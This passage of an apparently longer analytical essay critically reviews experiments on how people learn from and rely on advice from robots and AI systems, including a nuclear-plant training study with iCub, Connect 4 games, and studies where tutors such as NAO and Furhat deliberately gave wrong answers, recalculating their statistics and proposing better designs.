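The scenario questions used both words and pictures. In an invented example, the safety rods are up, fission is under way, the regulatory rods are in the middle, and the learner has to say what happens if the operator lowers the regulatory rods. The options are that fission stops, that the core heats up faster and the steam generator loses water faster, that the water level rises, or that nothing changes. The second is correct. A self-taught learner has probably lowered those rods several times and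 watched the gauges, while a learner with the robot may have heard that a water level of 25 or below is a reason to add water, which doesn't answer the question.

No other part of the test showed a significant difference. But those parts had at most nine questions each, and scores on so few questions are noisy, so the self-taught group may also have known more about the plant's goals, rods and rules.

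### The group that did not differ significantly

The results section leaves out the robot group with classical explanations, which implies that its scores did not differ significantly from the self-taught group's. It would be easy to conclude that this version of the robot did no harm, but that is probably wrong. The F-value depends on how far apart all five averages are, so we can use it and the three reported gaps to work out the fourth. The missing gap comes to about one standard deviation on the whole test and about 1.1 on the scenario questions. (The same calculation reproduces the F-values for actions, energy and anomalies in training, where Matarese and colleagues report all four gaps.)

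That gap was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for comparing every pair among five groups, but it would have been if it were the only comparison. The robot group with classical explanations therefore probably also did worse than the self-taught group, though by less than the others.

In the discussion section of the same preprint, Matarese and colleagues give a different exception. They write that the self-taught group differed significantly from every group except the computer group with contrastive explanations, although their results give p = 0.02 for that comparison. They attribute the exception to one participant in the group, whose score was more than two standard deviations from the group's average. Matarese's thesis contains the same conflict, and according to a caption there, the self-taught group outperformed all the others. The researchers may have mixed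 up two labels or written the discussion from an earlier analysis.

The estimate of about one standard deviation applies whichever group was the exception, because the groups were nearly the same size. Matarese adds that removing the unusual participant would easily make the difference significant. That isn't a good reason to remove anyone, because in a group of 10 or 11, chance alone would put somebody that far from the average about a quarter of the time.

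### Why might the self-taught group have learned more?

The simplest explanation is practice, since people who never stopped to ask fitted more steps into the half hour and saw the effects of more actions. Matarese and colleagues favour a second possibility, that these people explored more, perhaps because no expert was there to see them fail, and took the plant into states that a well-advised learner never sees. The researchers also suspect that assisted learners accepted advice uncritically, a tendency called automation bias.

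If the amount of practice or the number of anomalies determined the test scores, the assisted groups with more of either should have scored higher. The table shows roughly how many standard deviations each group scored below the self-taught group.

| Group | Actions in training | Anomalies in training | Whole test | Scenario questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, classical | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
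| Computer, contrastive | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Robot, classical | 1.9 | 2.0 | about 1 | about 1.1 |
| Robot, contrastive | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The computer group with contrastive explanations took considerably more actions than the other computer group but scored almost the same. If practice had helped them as much as the self-taught group's lead implies, they should have scored about half a standard deviation higher. The robot groups caused the fewest anomalies, but their test scores were slightly closer to the self-taught group's than the computer groups' scores were. This is evidence that neither the number of actions nor the number of anomalies explains the scores by itself, but it is weak because the groups were tiny, the robot and computer groups were in different countries, and the two estimated figures would move to another row if the discussion section is right about the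 exception.

Reluctance to fail in front of an expert is harder to assess. Most people would presumably be more embarrassed to damage the plant beside a humanoid robot than beside a talking computer, and the robot groups caused slightly fewer anomalies. But they did no worse on the test. Matarese and colleagues don't report measuring whether learners felt watched or judged, so this idea remains a guess.

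The evidence for uncritical acceptance is that learners in all four assisted groups most often responded to a suggestion by switching to it. However, the program ran the plant nearly optimally, so learners who thought hard about each suggestion would also have switched most of the time. People who asked why on a larger share of steps also switched more often, with correlations of 0.601 for the computer and 0.768 for the robot. They may have found the reasons convincing, or they may have relied on the agent for everything. If acceptance was uncritical, people who switched more should have got lower test scores. Matarese reports how switching was related to energy, actions and anomalies, but not how it was related to test scores.

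Matarese and colleagues also suggest possible reasons drawn from other people's research. Kulesza and colleagues observed that explanations that are too simple can demand more mental effort, and Chromik and colleagues found that people can overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained. The plant experiment tested neither possibility, and Matarese and colleagues accept that they would need to investigate further before blaming any cognitive bias.

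The researchers don't discuss the fact that assisted learners had more to find out. They wanted these learners to discover the rules behind the program's choices as well as the plant's goals and rules. The self-taught group had only the plant to figure out, and the multiple-choice questions were all about the plant. Since the program ran the plant well, learning the program's rules would have taught people something about the plant too, but probably less than spending the same time moving rods.

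The experiment can't separate these causes, because having an expert to ask changed everything at once, and several of them may have contributed.

### How much weight can the result bear?

With 10 or 11 self-taught people, the size of their advantage is very uncertain. Compared with the robot group that received contrastive explanations, their advantage on the whole test has a rough 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 standard deviations, which ranges from a modest benefit to a very large one. The scenario result is firmer, with an interval of about 0.7 to 2.7, and would remain statistically significant after a further correction for testing several parts of the test separately. But, as with the training results, every comparison relies on the same few self-taught people, who were not randomly assigned to work alone.

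The difference in country can't fully explain why the self-taught group did better. The computer groups were in Germany and the other groups were in Italy, which could have exaggerated the self-taught group's lead over the computer groups. But the self-taught group also beat one of the robot groups, which was in the same city.

The researchers wrote the test themselves and acknowledge that they may have built biases into it, although they followed published advice on writing multiple-choice questions. The subject matter of the questions is a more serious concern. Nearly half of those Matarese lists asked about the effects of actions, which a learner can observe every time she acts. Questions about which action an expert would take might have favoured people who had heard an expert's choices for half an hour. So the result supports the claim that the self-taught group was better at predicting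 what actions would do, but not the broader claim that people understand more when they learn alone.

This result also comes from a single task that suits learning by trial and error. The gauges respond at once, damage only means restarting, and half an hour is enough time for many attempts. People might learn much less alone if feedback came slowly or mistakes had serious consequences. Robot tutors have improved learning in other tasks.

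### The missing baseline in information power

Information power in this experiment was in effect the average test score, so it could make a harmful robot look useful. Suppose people with the robot averaged 60% and people working alone averaged 75%. The robot's information power would be 0.60, while having no robot would score 0.75. A robot whose users learned nothing would still score about 0.25, because they could guess.

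In their 2023 plan, Matarese and colleagues credited the system with everything a beginner learned while using it, but they had no results then. *How informative is your XAI?* makes the same assumption, which is more surprising because it appeared in January 2025, about a year after Matarese reported the self-taught group's scores in his thesis. The article lists what other researchers need to use the measure: a suitable task, an expert program, non-expert users, at least two approaches to compare, and tests of understanding and generalisation. The list does not include a group that works without help.

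Information power could mislead even when it is used only to compare explanations with each other, where subtracting the same unaided score from both systems would leave the difference between them unchanged. Imagine a robot whose explanations are so tedious that people stop asking after five minutes. They would spend the other 25 minutes practising alone and might score nearly as well as the self-taught group. A second robot with clear explanations might hold people's interest throughout and leave them less time to practise, so they score lower. The tedious robot would then rank higher on information power, although it had told its users almost nothing.

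The formula's accuracy term also means that an inaccurate program lowers its users' scores even for rules they discovered by moving the rods themselves. It would be better to drop this term and report the difference between assisted and unaided learners' scores. Bad advice would then lower the result only as much as it reduced what people learned. Researchers would still have to decide whether to give unaided learners the same time or the same number of steps.

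### Experiments that could separate the causes

Each of the main explanations predicts something different if an experimenter changes one part of the training.

| Change to the training | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the same number of steps. | More practice | The self-taught advantage disappears. |
| The experimenter asks some assisted learners to damage the plant in as many different ways as they can. | More exploration | They score higher than other assisted learners who took as many steps. |
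| Some self-taught learners sit beside a silent robot that they believe is an expert. | Reluctance to fail | They cause fewer anomalies and score lower than people who are alone. |
| Some assisted learners hear the suggestion and reason only after confirming their action. | Uncritical acceptance | They score higher than people who hear the same advice beforehand. |

Fixing the number of steps is the easiest change, and *How informative is your XAI?* already allows for it. To keep assisted learners from spending longer at the plant, an experimenter could pair each self-taught learner with an assisted one and freeze the self-taught learner's panel whenever the assisted learner is asking a question or listening. Both would then take about the same number of steps in the same half hour. If the self-taught learner still did better on the test, the difference in practice could not be the reason.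 But self-taught learners could use the pauses to think about what they had just seen, so the experimenter might give them an unrelated task during each pause.

Asking people to damage the plant also gives them permission to fail, so higher scores could mean that they had been reluctant to damage it before, not that they understood the task better afterwards. The silent robot helps distinguish these explanations because it adds an onlooker but no advice. Delaying the advice prevents people from copying it on that step but keeps their listening time about the same.

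Any of these experiments would need far more people, randomly assigned and preferably in one place. An experimenter needs about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. She should also repeat the original fixed-time comparison. Otherwise, if the self-taught advantage vanished when everyone took the same number of steps, she could not tell whether practice had caused the advantage or the first result had been a fluke. Testing the practice explanation alone would therefore take four groups, or about 256 people.

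## Do people follow a robot more than a screen?

In the plant experiment, people followed the robot more than the computer only when they had heard a contrastive explanation, and the evidence for that difference is weak.

Matarese and colleagues sorted learners' moves into three types. Suppose the robot suggests adding water. If the learner has already chosen to add water, the two agree from the start. If she has chosen to lower the regulatory rods, she can either keep her choice or switch to the robot's. Her switching rate is the percentage of steps on which she switches.

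On steps where learners asked why and heard a contrastive explanation, they switched 65.37% of the time with the robot and 47.08% of the time with the computer (t = 2.226, p = 0.038). The researchers found no significant difference after classical explanations or for what-questions, which ask for a suggestion without a reason. These results partly confirm their prediction that the robot would persuade people more.

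### A fragile difference

The published numbers don't quite agree with each other. Beside the two percentages, Matarese and colleagues give spreads of 6.68 for the robot and 6.1 for the computer. These are almost certainly standard errors, which estimate how much a group's average would vary from one sample of people to another. In that case, t should be the difference between the percentages divided by their combined standard error:

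65.37 − 47.08 = 18.29

√(6.68² + 6.1²) ≈ 9.05

18.29 / 9.05 ≈ 2.02

With 21 or 22 people, a t of 2.02 gives a p-value just under 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Rounding is too small to explain the gap between 2.02 and 2.226, and treating the spreads as standard deviations doesn't explain it either, because t would then be above 6. There may be a misprint, and whether the result is significant depends on which number is wrong. Either way, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 37 percentage points.

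Matarese and colleagues also had many chances to find a difference. If they compared the robot with the computer on all three types of move, for both types of explanation and both types of question, they ran 12 tests. With 12 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. These tests overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but they don't mention correcting for multiple tests. Also, the robot group was in Italy and the computer group was in Germany, so the Italian participants may just have been more willing to take advice.

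Another problem is that the switching rate depends on how often people already agreed with the advice. For example, two learners might each ask why on 40 steps. One agrees with the robot from the start on 8 steps, keeps her own choice on 6 and switches on 26. The other agrees with the computer from the start on 16 steps, keeps his own choice on 5 and switches on 19. Their switching rates are 65% and about 48%, much like the real averages. But when they disagreed with the advice, both switched about four times in five. The second learner's switching rate was lower mainly because he already agreed with the advice more often.

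This could have happened at the plant, because the computer group seemed to know slightly more about nuclear power beforehand. Matarese and colleagues report no significant difference in how often people agreed from the start, but with about 11 people in each group they could easily have missed one. The percentage of disagreements in which people switched would be a better measure, but they don't report it.

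Even a switch doesn't always mean that a learner changed her mind. Learners had to choose an action before they could ask for advice, so a learner with no idea what to do might press any button just to ask. If she then takes the robot's suggestion, the program records a switch, although she had no opinion to begin with.

Matarese and colleagues' tests do not support their claim that people relied more on the robot after contrastive explanations than after classical ones. They found a significant difference between the robot and the computer, but they report no test showing that the two robot groups switched at different rates. They also say elsewhere that the type of explanation made no difference to how people behaved with the robot.

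### The same advice from a robot, a computer and a person

A larger experiment gives better evidence that people start out more willing to follow a robot. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) analysed data from 75 people. Participants saw two red discs flash one after the other, then touched a screen to reproduce the distance between them. They were then shown a partner's estimate and could settle on any point between the two estimates. A third of them believed that the partner was another person, a third that it was the robot iCub and a third that it was a computer, but the same program produced the partner's estimates for everyone.

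The researchers measured influence as the distance a participant moved towards her partner's estimate, divided by the distance between the two estimates. If she estimates 10 centimetres, her partner estimates 14 and she settles on 11, the influence is 0.25. This measure is more sensitive than a switching rate because it records partial changes of mind. The quality of the advice was the same in all three groups, so it can't explain any difference in influence between them.

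People moved further towards the robot's estimates than towards the computer's or the other person's. The difference was large at first and shrank as they saw more of the partner's answers. Nobody told them how accurate anyone was, so Zonca and colleagues conclude that people began with a higher opinion of the robot and revised it with experience. If the same happens at the plant, a robot's advantage over a computer might be largest in the first few minutes and matter less after half an hour.

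One other difference was that participants in the robot group met iCub before they started. It turned towards them, greeted them, followed their faces with its gaze and told them that they would play a game together. The computer group had no such introduction, so the robot's extra influence may have come from this friendly meeting rather than from what people already believed about robots. The robot's physical presence during the task can't have been the cause, because it was out of sight.

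Following the partner was sensible, because its estimates were off by about 10% of the true length on average, while participants' own estimates were off by about 20%. Yet people in all three groups rated themselves as more accurate than their partner. They rated the robot's accuracy 6.24 out of 10 and the computer's 5.52, although the two were equally accurate. With 25 people in each group, chance could explain that difference. If anything, people trusted a good adviser too little, and the robot's extra influence would have partly corrected that.

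Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *The role of reciprocity in human-robot social influence*, describe the robot and computer groups in more detail. The two articles report identical accuracy ratings for these groups, so they clearly cover the same people and aren't independent evidence. The second article also reports that participants used the partner's answers but didn't get better at judging lengths. Their own estimates were no more accurate once they could see the partner's than when they had done the task alone, whether the partner was a robot or a computer. This is understandable, since they didn't realise that the partner was more accurate and had no other feedback to learn from.

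In a later stage, the participant and the partner took turns to make the final decision. The partner moved a long way towards some participants' estimates and hardly at all towards others'. When a robot partner moved a long way towards their estimates, participants lost confidence in its ability but were unwilling to show it that they had. Zonca and colleagues interpret this unwillingness as reciprocity, the tendency to take more notice of someone who has taken notice of you.

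People may follow a robot partly out of politeness. In the plant experiment, iCub made eye contact when it spoke and had a friendly expression, so some learners might have felt rude ignoring a reason they had just asked for. But iCub could not act, so it never gave way to them, and the experiment did not measure whether learners followed it out of politeness or because its reasons persuaded them.

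### Who followed the robot at Connect 4?

Neither of these comparisons shows whether giving reasons makes people follow a robot more. In his thesis, Matarese describes a relevant earlier experiment in which 22 people teamed up with iCub to play Connect 4 against a computer. (Players take turns dropping discs into a seven-column grid and try to get four in a row.) Participants first played ten games alone. They then played with iCub, which told them after each choice whether it agreed and, if not, which column it would pick. In the last phase, it also gave a reason whenever it disagreed.

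The reason was a picture of a similar board position in which iCub would have made the move the participant wanted, so that she could look for the difference that changed its choice. Such explanations are called counterfactual because they show what would have to change for the robot to decide differently.

Everyone received counterfactual explanations, but the boards came from two sources. For half of the participants, iCub picked the closest match from more than 11,000 positions in games played by its own program. For the other half, it picked from an average of 198 positions that had come up in the participant's own games during the experiment. The boards it picked this way were usually a worse match, but the participant had seen them before. Nobody told participants where the boards came from.

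People who saw boards from their own games switched to iCub's move significantly more often than they kept their own move (p = 0.009), but people who saw boards from the larger collection did not. Matarese concludes that explanations drawn from shared experience are more persuasive, even when less precise.

This result is less certain than the statistics make it look. The study compared 11 people with 11 others, but the test of whether the groups differed has 324 degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information the data contain. That is the number one would get by treating 22 people × 5 games × 3 types of move as 330 separate observations and subtracting 6 for the group averages. The tests of decision times at the plant had the same problem, but it is worse here because the three percentages for a game add up to nearly 100, so two of them almost determine the third.

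Matarese found no significant difference in iCub's persuasiveness between the phase without explanations and the phase with them, for either kind of board. The games with explanations always came last, so any change could have come from practice or from getting used to the robot.

The preference for iCub's moves was strongest among weaker players, who had won less often than average when alone. The seven weaker players who saw boards from their own games switched to iCub's move far more often than they kept their own (p < 0.001). Matarese takes this as a warning about letting inexperienced people use expert robots. But these players had good reason to follow iCub, because its program won about 90% of its games, while participants won about 25% of theirs alone.

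People who scored higher on agreeableness, a trait that covers warmth and cooperativeness, also switched more often in the phase with explanations (a correlation of 0.62). Matarese found no such link in the phase without them. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.8, and he tested several traits using a very short questionnaire. In the plant experiment, Matarese and colleagues found no links between personality and behaviour during training with the same robot.

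He also reports that people who had taken part in earlier iCub experiments followed the robot more, after adjusting for other characteristics. Without that adjustment, the correlation was only 0.054. Of the participants whose questionnaires he analysed, 90% had already been in an iCub study, so this result must depend on about two newcomers.

### Could players repeat the robot's moves?

After each phase, participants solved 20 puzzles by picking the best move for a given board. After the phases with iCub, the program took these puzzles from games the participant had just played, at positions where she had chosen a different move from the robot's. Matarese wanted to see whether she would now play the robot's move without being told.

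Among people who had seen boards from their own games, those who had followed iCub less than half the time mostly repeated their own moves. The others, who had followed it more, chose its moves about as often as their own. Matarese suggests that people absorbed little of the robot's strategy unless they followed it. But someone who rejected a suggestion because she thought it was wrong would naturally reject it again, whether or not she understood the idea behind it. The groups had only five and six people. The statistics also seem to contain a mistake, since an F of 21.49 would give a much smaller p-value than the reported 0.013.

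People's first choices came to match iCub's more often with each phase. In the games they played alone, those whose choices matched iCub's more often also won more (a correlation of 0.603), so playing like iCub was probably an improvement. People may have learned this from the robot, but Matarese acknowledges that the improvement could be due to time spent playing. Nobody played alone for the whole experiment, so there is no group to compare them with.

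### Explanations and leaving a job to the robot

The Connect 4 experiment measured whether people took advice, while Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022), in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, measured whether people left a job to a robot. In their online experiment, 72 people worked with RescueBot, a virtual robot that moved around a simple on-screen map. Together they had to find eight injured people and animals in a set order and carry them to safety within ten minutes.

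RescueBot communicated in one of four ways. A silent version asked for help only when it had to. A transparent version announced what it was doing, such as moving to a particular area, and an explainable version added why, such as to pick up a particular victim. An adaptive version usually gave each reason only once, and in the last five minutes it sent only the most important messages.

Verhagen and colleagues defined reliance as the percentage of the victims a participant found first that RescueBot then rescued. If she found four first and the robot rescued one of them, her reliance was 25%. People relied more on the adaptive version than on the silent or transparent versions, and more on the explainable version than on the silent one. The researchers report no significant difference between the explainable and transparent versions.

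The plant experiment has no group that hears what the robot would do but never why. The comparison between the transparent and explainable versions is the closest substitute, and it gives little support to the idea that reasons by themselves make people rely on a robot. The adaptive version produced the most reliance even though it gave fewer reasons than the explainable one. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because four versions allow six comparisons. If the researchers had corrected for all six, only the difference between the adaptive and silent versions would have remained significant.

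People's reliance on the robot also didn't match their trust in it. They trusted all three talkative versions more than the silent one, but they trusted the explainable version no more than the transparent one. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that people left victims to RescueBot because it had said it was on its way to collect them. This is ordinary coordination between teammates, and people can do it without thinking more highly of the robot. The team's overall performance didn't differ significantly between the four versions, so there is no sign that the extra reliance did harm.

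### Did learners at the plant rely on the advice too much?

Matarese and colleagues claim that people over-relied on the robot and the computer, citing in part how often learners switched. But the program ran the plant nearly optimally, so the experiment can't show over-reliance in the sense of following wrong advice. When a learner disagreed with the program, rejecting its advice was far more likely to be a mistake than accepting it.

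Some people seem to have followed the advice too little in training. With both the robot and the computer, the more often people kept their own choice, the smaller the share of their steps that produced energy (correlations of −0.484 and −0.572). People who switched more produced less energy in total (−0.559 and −0.513), but they also took fewer actions, and Matarese reports no significant correlation between switching and the share of steps that produced energy. Following the advice seems to have slowed them down rather than led them into bad decisions.

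The Connect 4 experiment has a similar problem. Matarese writes of "blind reliance" on the robot's suggestions, but iCub commented on every move, so people who followed it blindly would have won about as often as its program did alone. Participants won less often than that, and those who switched to its suggestions more won more (correlations of 0.498 without explanations and 0.454 with them). Its advice was occasionally wrong, and he thinks people failed to notice, but on average they would have done better by following it more.

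The plant data could still show over-reliance in the other sense, relying on help so much that learning suffers. Matarese and colleagues accept that following the program looks like the best strategy for performing well, but they reasonably argue that it can leave people less able to deal with new situations. The lower test scores of the assisted groups fit this argument. A learner who wants to understand the plant can be wrong to follow every suggestion, even when that is the right way to produce energy.

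But if following suggestions was what harmed learning, the people who followed most should have learned least. The robot group with contrastive explanations had a switching rate 18 points higher than the matching computer group, and its test scores were about the same. Either the extra switching did no harm or the difference in switching wasn't real. (The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect.)

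The switching rate also doesn't fully measure how much people depend on the robot. Someone who asks on five steps and switches every time has a rate of 100% but does most of the work alone, so they rely on the robot far less than someone who asks on every step and switches half the time. Matarese and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people asked, but they don't say how many questions people asked.

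Besides automation bias, they suggest that people relied on the advice out of a lack of curiosity or too strong a focus on completing the task. They report no measure of any of these, and they accept that whether cognitive bias played a role needs further study. The study included no bad suggestions, which could have separated careful learners from uncritical ones, so the claim that people relied too much on the advice depends on the test scores. Those scores may be lower just because assisted learners had less practice.

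## Do learners notice when the robot is wrong?

The plant experiment doesn't show whether learners notice when the robot is wrong, because Matarese and colleagues counted the learners' errors, and their robot made hardly any mistakes for people to catch. An experimenter has to compare how people respond to good and bad advice to find out.

### How to measure error detection

Suppose a robot makes 80 right suggestions and 20 wrong ones. One learner accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 60% of the wrong ones. She discriminates between them, but poorly, because she still accepts 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions. Another learner accepts 90% of both. He rejects some suggestions, but he is equally likely to reject right and wrong ones, so he doesn't discriminate at all. If the robot were never wrong, the two learners would look the same, because both accept 90% of its right suggestions.

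A more suspicious learner might accept 50% of the right suggestions and 20% of the wrong ones. The gap is again 30 points, but she rejects half of the good advice along with most of the bad. An experimenter therefore needs to report both rates as well as the gap.

Like the switching rate at the plant, an acceptance rate depends on how often people already agreed with the advice. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, avoid this by using two measures that cover only disagreements:

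Relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / all cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right

Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong

Suppose a learner starts out wrong ten times when the robot is right, and switches to its answer nine times. Her relative AI reliance is 90%. She also starts out right five times when the robot is wrong, and keeps her answer twice, so her relative self-reliance is 40%. Adding the two and subtracting 100% gives 30%, which is the gap between how often she switches when the robot is right and how often she switches when it is wrong. A learner who switches at the same rate in both cases scores zero, whether that rate is high or low.

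These measures are undefined (0/0) for a person whose first answers all match the AI's. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) sets both to 50% in that case. The person's gap is then zero, the same as for someone who can't tell good advice from bad, although this person never had to choose between their own answer and the AI's.

The experimenter also has to decide how often the robot should be wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had an AI help people with 30 mazes in their easier conditions and made it wrong on exactly six, placed at random. Fewer errors would leave little to measure, and with many more, people might learn to ignore the AI. A similar setup would be fairly easy at the plant, where the robot could suggest the action with the lowest Q-value on a random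 fifth of steps.

### A sociable robot that gives bad advice

Bruzzo and colleagues had the robot iCub give people either right or deliberately wrong suggestions on two puzzles, while behaving either socially or non-socially. In the Tower of Hanoi, players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. In the Fifteen Puzzle, they slide numbered tiles around a square frame until the numbers are in order. The researchers recorded how many moves people needed and how long they took.

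People did best when the social robot gave right suggestions and worst when it gave wrong ones. Wrong suggestions from the non-social robot didn't affect performance.

Bruzzo and colleagues wanted to know whether a robot's social behaviour could hide its errors. Their results fit that idea, but they also fit a simpler one, that people follow a sociable robot more often whatever it suggests. People would then do better when its advice was good and worse when it was bad, even if they spotted errors equally well with both robots. They may also have paid little attention to the non-social robot, and so avoided following its bad advice without noticing it was wrong.

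The number of moves doesn't show whether a learner noticed the robot's mistake. A tower of three discs takes at least seven moves, and a learner who follows a wrong first suggestion and then corrects it can finish in eight. She may have seen that the suggestion was wrong and followed it out of politeness, or she may have realised only after moving the disc. Everyone in these comparisons also had a robot, so the results don't show whether learning with a sociable robot that gives good advice works better than practising alone.

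### Easy sums with a wrong robot

The errors were much more obvious in a study by Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, at two Tanzanian primary schools. Fifty-four pupils, aged nearly 13 on average, each worked through nine maths problems with NAO, a small humanoid robot. The language model GPT-4 generated what the robot said, in Swahili. The robot introduced itself to half of the pupils as a teacher and to the other half as a friend who was also learning.

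Five of the problems were hard ones from national exams, and the robot helped pupils solve them. The other four were easy sums, and the robot disagreed with every answer pupils gave. If a pupil answered correctly, the robot argued for a wrong answer. For instance, it claimed that 10 × 3 is 13 because ten on one hand and three on the other make 13.

Nearly all the pupils could do this kind of sum, since 51 of the 54 had got four similar ones right in a written test beforehand. Yet 13 pupils changed at least one right answer to the robot's wrong one, and ten of them did so at least twice.

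Rutatola and colleagues write in their abstract that pupils often accept the robot's answers even when they recognise them as incorrect. "Often" seems too strong. Their percentages imply that pupils changed 26 of 216 answers (12%) from right to wrong, and three-quarters of the pupils never gave up a right answer. But the pupils had probably known these sums for years, so even 12% is a lot.

Pupils changed 14 of 108 answers from right to wrong when the robot was presented as a fellow learner, and 12 of 108 when it was presented as a teacher. The researchers also suggest that the robot was more persuasive as a fellow learner, because these made up 93% of all changes in that group, compared with 57% in the teacher group. But the percentage is lower for the teacher mainly because pupils in that group also changed nine answers that had been wrong to begin with. Most pupils in the fellow-learner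 group saw the robot as a teacher anyway.

The test after the session had no easy sums, so it can't show whether any pupil still believed the robot's answers.

### Arguing about electric circuits

Errors are harder to notice when the learner is unsure of the answer. In *Sense and Sensibility* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2025), 40 Swedish high-school students judged whether eight statements about electric circuits were true or false. After a student chose an answer, Furhat, a robot head with a projected face, agreed or disagreed and gave four arguments. The student then gave a final answer. Furhat argued for the right answer on six statements and the wrong one on two, and students got no feedback on any of them.

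When students disagreed with the robot, they switched to its answer 83 times out of 94 (88%) when it was right and 34 times out of 45 (76%) when it was wrong. Their relative AI reliance, the rate at which they switched to right answers, was therefore 88%, while their relative self-reliance, the rate at which they resisted wrong ones, was only 24%. The researchers found no significant difference between responses to right and wrong arguments. However, a rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −1 to 27 points, so the students may still have had some ability to tell right arguments from wrong ones.

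The researchers put the wrong arguments on two questions that should have been the easiest, judging by a test the students had taken a month earlier. But the questions don't seem to have been easy on the day. Only 45 of the 80 first answers to them were right (56%), barely more than guessing would give, compared with 105 of 160 (66%) on the four questions of supposedly medium difficulty. Many students probably didn't know the answers to the "easy" questions, which would have made it hard to notice that the robot was wrong.

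González-Oliveras and colleagues conclude that 30 of the 40 students went along with the wrong answer on both questions. This overstates the robot's influence, because 35 of the 69 wrong final answers to those questions were already wrong before the robot gave its view. Those 35 cases are still a different kind of failure, which relative self-reliance doesn't count. In each one, the student heard four bad arguments for a wrong answer and didn't correct it.

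The researchers also varied how certain the robot seemed. It showed certainty through firm wording, faster speech and a direct gaze, and doubt by hedging, pausing and half-closing its eyes. On the four medium questions, students who disagreed with the robot switched 94.4% of the time when it seemed certain, 82.6% when it was neutral and 71.4% when it seemed uncertain.

These percentages match 17 switches out of 18, 19 out of 23 and 10 out of 14. The researchers report p = 0.001 for the difference between certain and uncertain, using a model that adjusts for student ability and question difficulty. A simple exact test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.14, so the evidence for the effect looks much weaker than they suggest.

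A bigger problem with using this result to argue that robots should express doubt is that the robot was right on all four of those questions and always sounded neutral on the two where it was wrong. The experiment therefore suggests that hesitation makes students reject good advice, but it doesn't test whether hesitation helps them catch bad advice. To help them do that, the robot would have to hesitate more when it was wrong, which requires a program that can tell when it is likely to be wrong.

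Students with more experience with language models also followed the wrong arguments more (p = 0.038). But the researchers checked answers to about two dozen questions on personality, learning and attitudes, so one or two results like this could easily come up by chance.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

If a learner notices that the robot is wrong but follows it anyway, her final answer won't show that she noticed, so researchers need another way to find out.

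Rutatola and colleagues interviewed the pupils. Most said they had recognised the robot's wrong answers, and some thought these were a trick to test their understanding. Pupils who had switched to the robot's answer said they had put aside their doubts because it had been right about the hard problems. One had noticed that the robot congratulated pupils on right answers and corrected only wrong ones, and concluded that a correction must mean a mistake, a sensible inference that would have been correct if the robot had been reliable.

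But the interviews are fairly weak evidence of what the pupils noticed at the time. The researchers asked a leading question: why had the pupils changed their answers even though they knew the robot was wrong? They also told the pupils about the deception immediately after the experiment, possibly before interviewing them. A 13-year-old who had just agreed that 10 × 3 is 13 had an obvious reason to say she had known it was wrong, which was to avoid embarrassment.

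The Swedish study found similar hints. When González-Oliveras and colleagues asked students afterwards where the robot had been more and less convincing, students tended to say it was less convincing on the questions where its arguments were wrong. Some may have had doubts that they didn't act on. But the researchers point out that the questionnaire may have led students to suspect that the robot had not always been right, and so to reconsider.

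Asking during the task would be better. Before each final answer, a learner could privately state how likely she thinks the robot is to be right. If she says 30% but still switches to the robot's wrong answer, she noticed a problem and deferred, whereas 90% means she missed it. Being asked might make her more suspicious, so some learners should do the task without the question.

Telling people that the robot can be wrong may help those who defer to it, but it gives little help to those who can't recognise an error. Rutatola and colleagues consider warning pupils in advance, though they worry that pupils might learn less from a tutor they can't fully trust. Three of the four teachers in their study thought that pupils could correct the robot, but only on problems they already knew how to solve, which is discouraging because people mostly want a tutor for problems they can't yet solve.

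### Do reasons help people catch errors?

In principle, a robot that gives a reason gives the learner something to check. If the robot at the plant suggested adding water because the level was 25 or below, but the gauge showed 60, the learner could see that something was wrong without knowing how to run the plant.

Experiments on screens have had mixed results. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020), people could tell to some extent when an AI's prediction was wrong, and adding an explanation made no significant difference. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), explanations helped people classify images better while they had help, but also tended to make them copy the AI's wrong predictions. The explanations did not notably improve what people retained.

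Vasconcelos and colleagues found the opposite effect on over-reliance (following wrong advice), but only with their hardest mazes. The explanation was a highlighted path through the maze. A person can follow the path with her eyes and see whether it hits a wall, which is much quicker than solving a hard maze herself. She could solve an easy maze almost as quickly as she could check the path. Few explanations are this easy to check. A learner can check the plant robot's claim about the water level against a gauge, but the gauge doesn't show whether a low level is a good reason to add water.

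### Right advice with a wrong reason

An explanation can also be wrong when the suggestion is right. Spitzer and colleagues studied this with 136 people who identified birds in 12 pictures on a screen. For each picture, people named the bird, saw the AI's suggestion with either a written explanation or example pictures, and then answered again. The AI's suggestion was right for half of the pictures. The explanation was wrong for half of the right suggestions and half of the wrong ones, meaning it did not fit the species the AI had named.

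One experiment found that wrong explanations affected both how people relied on the AI and how accurate their final answers were. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a paper by Morrison and colleagues that seems to report the same experiment, in which wrong explanations made people less accurate, particularly non-experts. The AI's suggestions were wrong equally often with right and wrong explanations, so wrong explanations can lower accuracy beyond any effect of wrong suggestions.

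A wrong reason doesn't necessarily make a wrong suggestion more convincing. If an AI names the wrong bird and mentions a red breast that isn't in the picture, the mismatch may make people suspicious. A wrong suggestion with a reason that fits the picture could be more misleading.

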